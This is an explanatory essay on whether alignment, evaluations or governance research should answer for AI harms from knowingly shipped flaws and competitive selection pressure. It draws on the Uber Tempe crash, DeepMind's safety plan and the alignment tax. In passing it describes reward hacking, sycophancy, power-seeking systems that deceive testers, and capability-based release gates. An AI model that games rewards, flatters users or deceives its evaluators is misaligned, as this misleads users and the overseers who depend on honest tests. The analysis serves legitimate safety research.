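# Which research should answer for AI harms that cross risk categories: alignment, evaluations or governance

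## Harms from known flaws and from selection pressure

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort harms by cause, as either malfunction or misuse. Some harms fit neither category well. A developer may release a system that its own staff know is flawed. Competition may also favour systems and firms that cut corners, so that unsafe practices spread without anyone planning it. Such harms have both technical and social causes, and researchers disagree about whether responsibility for them belongs to technical alignment, evaluations or governance research.

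### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which described a field that divided its subject into misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as when they fake videos to cause political disruption. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in ways their makers did not intend. A typical example is a self-driving car that collides with something because its software misreads the surroundings.

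Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology shapes the incentives around it and how existing incentives shape the technology. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped cause the war even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

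Changing one agent's behavior, such as by deterring a malicious user or making an engineer more careful, would make harm from misuse or an accident much less likely. Structural risk is harm that comes from the incentives and environment around AI, so changing one actor would not prevent it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

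Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, advised against treating structure as a third category beside accidents and misuse. Anyone can examine an accident or a misuse structurally, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk "is structural". One can still ask how much incentives contributed to a given harm, but the crash that both texts use as an example shows how hard that is to answer.

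### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which was still in development. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

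The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling for a while on "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not place her fully in the car's path and register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

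Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. When avoiding a collision required more than this, the software entered "action suppression", in which it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and left the operator time to take over, without alerting her. It then braked up to the limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if the car had started braking then, it would not have reached its permitted maximum, which took 1.4 seconds. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms would have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

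The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

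The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34 percent of the driving time on public roads looking down towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. It went down to one after simplifying the second person's note-taking task, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

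The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails), listing these as contributing factors that stemmed from an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added that the event "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. Others have since argued over whether to call it an accident.

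### The 2019 account against the investigation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote nine months before the final report appeared. By their account, the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed brittle computer vision. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

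The early commentators were half right about detection. The sensors registered an object in good time, but the software did not recognise that a collision was coming until it was too late to prevent it within the software's own limits. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, that version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

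The article's account of the brake followed the official one at the time. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, issued in May 2018, said that Uber did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, in order "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives a more complicated account, in which Uber's own braking was delayed and capped and Volvo's was switched off.

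The motive is the weakest part of the article's account, since neither the board's findings nor its statement of probable cause mentions competitors or the chief executive. The article's phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety" appears word for word in a 2018 investigation by the news site Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. The employees alleged that the unit's leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, would close it, and wanted to give him a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product document set a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard.

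Although the timing is suggestive, the engineers' email gave safety as the reason: sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, and the human operator was there for real emergencies. Some insiders blamed poor communication between teams more than any wish to please. Business Insider also reported that Khosrowshahi and the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, later played down its story in answer to an employee's question and implied that it was not factual.

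The story about the chief executive therefore remains an allegation, accompanied by some documents. The NTSB's silence is only weak evidence against it, because the board does not assign fault and had little reason to rule on motives. Whittlestone's post repeats the alleged comparison with competitors as fact, and wrongly says that a passenger died, not a pedestrian. The structural argument does not depend on this story. The NTSB report records that Uber removed the second operator partly to put more cars on the road, and nobody disputes that this traded safety for pace.

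Each label fits part of the case. "Accident" fits the software, which lost track of a woman each time it reclassified her. "Misuse" loosely fits the operator, who broke a rule against phones but meant no harm. "Structural" fits the regulatory setting. Arizona required no application before a company tested such cars with an operator aboard, and the federal regulator only invited developers to submit safety self-assessments. By late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 held testing permits in California. But the crash does not meet the strict test for a structural harm, because an attentive operator alone would probably have prevented it, and Volvo's brakes might have too. Neither would have changed the pressure on the next car or on the several dozen other developers testing at the time.

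### Knowing deployment and selection pressure

A case like this involves two different processes that the three labels don't clearly distinguish. Knowing deployment means releasing an AI system although people in the organisation are aware of a flaw that could cause harm. Somebody decides to release it, or at least could have decided not to. Putting an unfinished car on public roads counts, since it exposes the public to the flaw just as selling the car would.

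Every Uber employee whom Business Insider interviewed said that engineers knew the software had trouble recognising pedestrians and predicting their paths. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block but did not build the software to do the same. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, sent a written warning to Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers. According to the news site The Information, he wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology had behaved poorly. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he put the frequency at nearly every other day. Uber's own records, which the NTSB reproduced, list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about eighteen months, and in 33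 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting more kinds of damage.

"Knowing" also comes in degrees. A comment under Whittlestone's post borrows a scale from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (the person should have known) and accident (nobody could have been expected to know). Here, knowing deployment covers oblique intent and recklessness but not negligence. Uber's conduct falls near the border between recklessness and negligence, and exactly where depends on how specific a warning must be to count as knowledge.

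Selection pressure is the tendency of users, markets or rivals to keep and spread the systems, behaviours or firms that win, whether or not they are safe. It can make systems less safe without anyone deciding to accept a danger. Suppose that ten teams tune a car's braking and the company funds the team with the smoothest demonstration. The winning software will probably brake less readily than the average entry, even though no engineer chose to give up safety for comfort. Investors can select firms in the same way, and users' ratings can select a trained model's behaviour.

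Uber had incentives of this type. According to Business Insider, some staff earned bonuses for hitting milestones quickly, and the company later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One such measure was distance driven without human help, which increases when an operator is slow to take over. Whittlestone's post describes a much larger version, in which competent and well-meaning organisations hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive.

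The two processes call for different responses. When someone decides to release a system with a known flaw, better information or a different penalty might change the decision. Selection pressure may still lead to harm even if everyone involved is well informed and careful. The two can also combine, as when selection produces a flaw that the developer later notices and ships anyway.

### Why a known flaw ships

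A developer that knows of a flaw and releases the system regardless is usually in one of three positions.

In some cases no fix exists. Nobody in 2018 could build a driving system that classified every object correctly, and the NTSB treated such errors as expected in a system under development. In such cases the developer can withhold the system, add other safeguards, or accept the risk.

In other cases a fix exists but takes too much money or time, or reduces performance too much. Volvo's brakes are an example. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. It had also put a second person back in each car, as Miller's email had proposed. Uber could have taken all these measures before the crash. The drawbacks of dropping action suppression are harder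 to judge. Uber reported no rise in false alarms without it, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

The third possibility is that the flaw helps the product succeed. If Business Insider's sources are right, a car with immature software gives a smoother ride when it responds to less of what its sensors detect. A clearer example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, which became a public issue in 2025 when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. Removing such a flaw can make the product less attractive to the people who choose it, so even a free and perfect fix might go unused.

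These three cases recur in all the arguments that follow, because a remedy that works for one of them may do nothing for another.

### What it means to claim a harm

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. It includes making systems interpretable, so that people have some insight into their behaviour, and robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances. Zwetsloot and Dafoe associated this work with accident risk. The comparable task for the Tempe car was to stop its software from discarding a pedestrian's track.

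An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, to inform a decision about it. One Uber employee called the unit's simulation testing before the crash "almost nonexistent". Simulating a mid-block crossing might have exposed the flaw before the crash.

Governance covers the laws, liability, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how developers build and release AI. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB recommended that the federal regulator require safety self-assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona vet applications before allowing tests.

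Researchers in alignment, evaluations and governance could all cite Herzberg's death as a reason for their work, but that is a very weak sense of "claiming" a harm. A research agenda is a programme of work with a stated problem and an account of how solving it would reduce harm. Researchers claim a harm in a stronger sense when they assert that solving their agenda's own problem would make that harm less likely, given how developers, users and rivals actually behave. They make a still stronger claim when they assert that the harm would shrink even if the other agendas made no progress. The question is which of these assertions each field can support, both for harms that somebody chose to risk and for harms that nobody chose.

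## How matching each agenda to one risk category leaves these harms out

A research group usually plans its work by sorting possible harms into categories, choosing the ones it can address and leaving the rest to others. Harms from known flaws and from selection pressure can be left out at several points, even if no one denies they are real. Researchers may look only at the last cause of a harm, rule its other causes out of scope, or assign it to a single category. A developer may also design the check a system must pass before release around one category of risk.

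### Looking only at the last cause

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists research problems that later work on AI safety commonly cites. It describes an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". It sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, using a cleaning robot as its example.

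The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect). If it earns reward for an environment free of messes, it may switch off its own vision so that it finds none (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but be able to check only now and then whether the robot is meeting it (a problem of scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or use methods learned on a factory floor in an office, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

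All five problems concern the robot's objective, supervision or training. The process that Amodei and colleagues divided up does not include the decision to sell the robot, so their list leaves out anything that goes wrong there. One of the paper's definitions also requires an accident to be unexpected. If testers have watched the robot break vases and the company sells it anyway, the next breakage is unintended but hardly unexpected. It would still count as an accident under the paper's looser definition, "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design.

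Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, so they left out privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, which they named as neighbouring topics with "both urgency and great promise". Their policy topic was how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning, whereas knowing deployment and selection pressure are mostly effects of the economy on the system. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a broader 2022 list by Hendrycks and colleagues added monitoring and "systemic safety", meaning the safety of the larger context in which people use a system. The 2024 paper's example is cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse, which are still quite different from a developer's own reasons for releasing a flawed product.

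Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems on the 2016 list with real incidents from before 2020 that seemed to match them. For safe exploration, they chose Uber's crash in Tempe and the May 2016 crash of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, which killed its driver while Autopilot was steering. Journalists had concentrated on engineering failures, such as the Tesla software's inability to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. But Raji and Dobbe argued that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public, and that the systems "were *expected* to fail".

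The outcome then depended on whether anyone would catch the failure. Uber had videos of its operators, but supervisors rarely watched them. The Tesla driver could have overridden the car at any time, a property that technical researchers study as "safe interruptibility". But he had come to rely on Autopilot too much, and the car's monitoring of how he handled the steering wheel did not keep him engaged. In both cases, people failed to use a working safety feature.

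Raji and Dobbe overstate one point when they report that the NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause, rather than the operator's inattention. Their argument about expectation doesn't depend on this claim. When engineers expect a system to fail, explaining why it failed explains only a small part of the harm.

Of Raji and Dobbe's examples, the one for negative side effects comes closest to a knowing choice. The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations, exposed customers' private viewing records. Customers brought a class action, and Netflix made concessions. Raji and Dobbe doubted that it would have done so without the unusually strong protection that US law gives to video records. They observed that screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, had yet to change companies' decisions much. They concluded that whoever controls a system can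 choose its goals "in knowing direct opposition" to other people's well-being, whereas the 2016 framing assumed a benevolent designer. The lawsuit shows that a "side effect" may be a harm that someone has already weighed and accepted, though a single case can't show how often companies do this.

In the example for scalable oversight, by contrast, a serious technical flaw did no direct harm because people noticed it and held back. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from treatment guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. It also adapted poorly to new evidence. US regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors rewrote their lung cancer guidelines,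 but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The hospital's project closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients. (Raji and Dobbe present the closure as a result of Watson's rigidity, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure.) The 2016 list would not distinguish this case from a harmful release.

### Ruling causes out of scope

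Google DeepMind's safety plan is more recent and much more detailed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explained how the company plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They took AGI to be a system that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They identified four areas of risk and grouped harms by the kind of remedy that would work. Misuse and misalignment are separate, for instance, because stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI system. The table below applies their definitions to a flaw that a developer knowingly ships.

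| Risk area | What it covers | Where a known flaw fits | Where the decision to release fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | Here, if the flaw is that the system helps such users | Not here: the developer is not acting against its own intent |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Here, if training taught the system the harmful behaviour | Not here: the area concerns what the system does |
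| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so | Here, if the system lacks ability or information | Not here: the area concerns what the system does |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or systems interact to cause harm that changing one of them would not have prevented | Rarely | Here, but only if changing one person's decision would not have prevented the harm |

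Suppose testers find that a chatbot is sycophantic, and managers release it because users like it. Shah and colleagues treat sycophancy as misalignment. They cite an experiment in which users told a model whether they liked an argument before asking for its opinion, and the model agreed with them 80 percent of the time. In their account, a model can "knowingly" cause harm without scheming, as long as the harm has an "intrinsic reason", a factor in the model or its training that the model could in principle predict. One such factor here is that human raters gave higher marks to answers they agreed with. Their plan therefore covers this flaw and offers remedies for it, including better oversight of training and monitoring after release.

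The managers' approval makes it unclear whether the chatbot is misaligned. Shah and colleagues call behaviour misaligned when its intrinsic reasons are ones that the system's designers "would not endorse". The chatbot is still misaligned if endorsing a behaviour means wanting it in an ideal product, but not if endorsing includes accepting the behaviour because it sells. On the second reading, the chatbot stops being misaligned when it is released, although nothing in it has changed. The first reading seems closer to what Shah and colleagues had in mind, because their scenarios feature developers who would object if they understood what the model was doing. They give much less attention to developers who understand and don't object.

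A perception error like the one in Tempe counts as a mistake because the category depends on what the system knew. It would still count as a mistake even if every engineer at the company knew about the fault.

The decision to release is harder to classify. If one executive could have stopped it, the harm is not structural, because changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. It isn't misuse, misalignment or a mistake either, so it falls into none of the four areas. If competition was so strong that any replacement would have made the same choice, the decision counts as structural, but Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks and mistakes from their scope.

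Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks and mistakes for different reasons. Structural risks, they argue, each need a bespoke approach, often involving new norms or institutions, which a single AI developer is badly placed to supply. That seems fair. They exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged release and keeping AI away from extreme stakes, has already made severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely. They expect it to do the same for AI "as long as we continue to apply" such precautions. But a developer that ships a known flaw has often skipped these precautions. Shah and colleagues come near this point when they write that competitive pressure in military AI "could lead to deployment of AI despite the risks". That is knowing deployment driven by selection pressure, but they give it as an example within an area that their plan leaves out.

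The plan also excludes harms based on their size. Shah and colleagues do not count a harm as severe if it happens regularly, such as a self-driving car crash. Herzberg's death would therefore fall outside the plan regardless of its risk category. This limit makes sense in a plan for preventing catastrophes, but it also excludes a flaw that does a little harm to a great many users.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and that many real scenarios will be mixtures. They call technical work "only half of the picture" and governance "equally if not more important", partly because a malicious user can switch to a less careful developer's model. They also want shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They expect alignment research to help with structural risks because it could let regulators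 require models to meet even loosely worded specifications.

For mixed cases, they suggest combining the remedies from each area involved. For the sycophantic chatbot, this gives a full set of technical remedies for the flaw but almost nothing for the pressure to release it, because the plan leaves structural risks to others. The plan therefore treats the harm as a training problem and omits the reasons for shipping the chatbot.

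### Filing each harm under one heading

Catalogues of risk face a related difficulty, because anyone counting the entries has to decide which category each one belongs in. The largest, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. It classifies risks by type of harm, using 7 domains divided into 24 subdomains, and by cause: who or what caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and when it occurs. About 86 percent of the entries contained enough information to classify by cause.

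| Question | Answers and shares |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

The coders classed 30 percent of risks as "other", meaning neither clearly intentional nor clearly unintentional. They used this code when a source did not specify intent or described something that could happen either way, such as an AI system infringing people's privacy through the data it collects, so the figure does not measure the harms at issue here. A developer's release of a system it knows is flawed would probably be coded as intentional instead, because Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as the "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and the developer can expect some harm from the flaw. The release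 would then share a code with terrorism and fraud. The most common combination in the database, a human intentionally causing harm after deployment, makes up 18 percent of entries, and the code does not distinguish an attacker from a careless company. The percentages also reflect what authors chose to write about, not how often the harms occur or how serious they are.

Coding by type of harm divides these cases differently. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, but their coders put each risk "in the single most relevant category". Usually one coder chose the category, consulting the team when necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same one.

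The entry for competitive dynamics describes AI developers or states racing for advantage, which makes them more likely to "release unsafe and error-prone systems". The entry for governance failure covers regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI development. Both belong to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, while unreliable systems belong to the domain of AI safety and failures, under lack of capability or robustness. If a company rushes out a faulty product to beat a rival and no regulator checks it, whoever classifies the case has to pick one of these three categories. An engineer who searches the database for system failures may then miss the role of competition, and a policy analyst may see that role but miss the technical fault.

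The term "selection pressures" appears in another entry, on risks from many AI systems interacting. Only 7 percent of the frameworks cover these risks, and the average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains.

Slattery and colleagues started with a 2022 classification of risks from language models and added entries for competitive dynamics and governance failures, because these were among the risks that most often didn't fit. They also concede that assigning each risk to either a human or an AI system is a simplification, since many risks come from the two interacting, and that the lists they collected rarely explain how this happens.

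The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of scientific evidence for policymakers, uses only three risk categories. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists them as malicious use; malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside intended parameters; and systemic risks, which are broader harms to society from widespread deployment. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists unreliability and possible loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks.

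Under the risk categories in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a known flaw would count as a malfunction, the same as a flaw nobody had noticed. Competition between developers fits the systemic category poorly, because that category covers what happens to society after AI has spread, while competition affects the earlier decision to release. This gap matters less in the report than it would in a research plan, because the report states that it makes no specific policy recommendations, so its categories do not assign work to anyone. They would if a government or funder used them to divide a budget.

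### Building release gates around one category

Even after harms have been sorted this way, one can still go unexamined when a company releases a model. Google DeepMind's procedure for misuse, as described by Shah and colleagues, shows how. The company first works out how an attacker could cause severe harm with a model and which capabilities the attack would need. It then sets a threshold for each dangerous capability, expressed as a score on a set of test tasks. If the model scores below the threshold, the company can argue that severe misuse is implausible and that the model needs no special safeguards. If it scores above, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting access, and then has testers try to break them.

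A capability gate makes sense for misuse, since an attacker gains little from a model that can't help. But it can miss known flaws such as flattery, because a chatbot that is useless for designing weapons would pass and could still flatter its users as much as any other. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so a model may even pass because of the same weakness that makes it error-prone.

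Their plans for misalignment go further and include trying to make a model misbehave on purpose to see how much harm it could do. But for the models of 2025, they considered it enough to show that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. A model with a flaw that causes only ordinary harm would also pass that test. Other company reviews may stop such a model, but if the flaw fits no category the gate covers, staff who report it may have no agreed point at which their knowledge must affect the decision.

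### What single categories are good for

There are good reasons to put each risk in a single category. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended that AI companies classify their risks. Such classifications usually aim for categories that do not overlap and together cover every risk. A good one reveals blind spots and gives managers and researchers a shared understanding of the risks. Separate categories also give each team a clear task and prevent double counting when harms are added up.

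Several groups can share the job of preventing a harm without counting it more than once. Double counting is a valid worry for statistics, and a database of fatalities should list Herzberg's death once. But in Tempe, one group could have fixed the software, another could have kept Volvo's brakes switched on, and a third could have watched the operators' videos. Koessler and Schuett describe bow tie analysis, a technique that makes such sharing explicit. The analyst draws one risk in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and marks the controls that could interrupt each path. The event appears once, and each control can have a different owner.

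A better argument for matching each agenda to one risk category is that it gives each team a clear task. If every team answers for every harm, it is hard to hold any of them to account, and DeepMind's alignment researchers could not write rules for rival companies. But this division only works if the categories leave nothing out, which Koessler and Schuett report is rarely achievable. They advise companies to maintain at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risk, because a single one will probably miss something important.

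Better categories might be enough to cover cases where people knowingly deploy a dangerous AI system. Risk managers in aviation use a scheme for classifying human failures that separates errors from violations, and routine violations from exceptional ones, so knowingly breaking a rule has its own category. In 2020, Critch and Krueger classified the ways a dangerous AI system might come into use. According to Koessler and Schuett, these included voluntary deployment by people who are malicious or merely indifferent. A company could add such a category to its own scheme without making the others overlap.

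Selection pressure is harder to fit into a list of risks, since there may be no single decision to classify. Koessler and Schuett warn that methods which trace a risk back along a single chain of causes are unsuitable for competitive dynamics. They suggest causal maps instead, in which participants draw arrows between events and look for feedback loops. Such a map can show a loop that doesn't fit naturally into a risk table of any length. For example, one company's early release can push a rival to release early too, which increases the pressure on the first company again.

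These omissions matter less if one group picks up what another sets aside. The literature as a whole covers both halves of the problem. Slattery and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of their documents discuss failures of AI systems, and that a similar share discuss socioeconomic and environmental harms, although that second category is broad and many of those documents may be about jobs or energy. Known flaws and competitive pressure therefore probably each appear on some group's agenda. It is less clear that any group's agenda covers a flaw together with the reasons for releasing a system that has it.

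## The case for alignment research: making safe systems cheap enough to ship

Alignment researchers can argue that their agenda addresses both flaws in AI systems and decisions to release flawed systems. They reason that developers ship flawed systems because safe ones cost more, so research that removes the extra cost also removes the reason for shipping the flaws. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the best case as one in which aligning a system does not reduce its performance, so "there is no reason to deploy an AI that is not aligned". If that is right, engineers can prevent some bad business decisions through technical work alone.

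### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra money or time a safe system requires, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. The tax ranges from zero to "Max Tax", the LessWrong entry's term for the case where aligning a system means losing all of its performance.

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 speech by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer whose 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* states one version of it in the title. Christiano explained that he might compromise on alignment if having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants were in tension with having a competent one.

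Jan Leike, another alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback on the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has so far only learned from large amounts of data, into a sufficiently aligned one. Leike warned that companies in a highly competitive market can't bear a large tax.

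An alignment method can be competitive in one respect but not in another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates schemes for training the most advanced AI systems to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but poor on date, because they would probably take longer to get working than other proposals. A developer in a hurry might reject such a scheme even if the finished system were just as good.

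Let *T* be the tax, with lost performance and time converted into money. Let *L* be what the developer expects to lose by shipping the unsafe version, for instance through lawsuits, recalls or bad publicity. A developer that cares only about its own gains and losses ships the unsafe version when *T* > *L*. If *T* is zero, even a slight risk of a lawsuit is enough to make it choose the safe version. But if *L* is also zero, the developer has no reason to prefer either version, so the argument holds only if *L* is at least slightly positive.

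### Lowering the tax or paying it

According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two approaches to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

Persuading companies to be cautious is difficult because the downsides of caution are easier to see in advance than the benefits. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* suggests that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had taken more precautions with their AI systems, if only to avoid the bad publicity. Before a release, though, companies are more aware that a faster rival may beat them and that the precautions may prove unnecessary. Each new developer also has to be persuaded, whereas one group can publish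 a cheap technique for everyone to use, including developers who care little about safety.

Cost and practicality influence the choice of techniques in Google DeepMind's safety plan. Shah and colleagues observe that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, and they favour measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. They note that removing a dangerous ability from a model entirely might harm legitimate uses too much to be practical. The company also reserves measures against model theft for more capable models, partly because these measures are often costly or delay a model's release. This capability gate avoids the expense for weaker models but doesn't make any of the measures cheaper.

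### Why anyone would ship a system they distrust

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked why anyone would deploy an AI system that will seek power in ways its makers did not intend. He first gave reasons to expect that they wouldn't. People would not fly if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, and makers of house-cleaning robots would struggle to run a profitable business if their robots tended to kill cats. Failures are also expensive, and he cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

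Carlsmith was therefore less worried about systems that plainly misbehave in tests than about those that behave well enough that people want to deploy them. Whether someone deploys such a system depends partly on how safe they believe it is, and they may be wrong because they tested too little or because the system deceived them. It also depends on what they stand to gain, which for Carlsmith includes profit, power, prestige, solving social problems, keeping up with a competitor, and stopping someone else from deploying a similar system first. Some decision-makers may expect to profit before anything goes wrong, or to contain the damage when it does.

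Carlsmith illustrated how strong the temptation to use a dangerous system could be by imagining that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and military strategies, but in some circumstances they would seize power. He expected the pressure to use them to grow with each pandemic or close election, even among people who knew the danger. These people would be acting recklessly rather than in ignorance, so their conduct would meet the definition of knowing deployment.

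Nearly all the temptations in this account, such as profits, vaccines and a lead over rivals, are benefits of having a capable system. A safe system would bring the same benefits if it were equally capable and ready just as soon. Carlsmith's case for concern includes the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. If alignment research made that premise false, people would still want these benefits but would no longer have to choose an unsafe system to get them. This is the best argument that a technical field can prevent harm from a commercial decision.

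Carlsmith's account also shows why a small remaining tax could matter. A developer comparing *T* with *L* may count only its own expected losses, much as companies that emit carbon do not bear the full cost of climate change. Each release may add little risk, but the risks add up across developers, and having more developers makes it more likely that one will be overconfident or careless. Carlsmith also points out that pharmaceutical companies compete without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of market forces, regulation and legal liability. Those influences work mainly by raising *L*, which they could do even if *T* stayed the same.

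### What a fix costs

Much of the development tax is researchers' time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits progress in alignment, and they built AI agents to do some of the work. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (March 2026) introduced an agent that needed little human help to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a disguised request that gets a model to break its rules).

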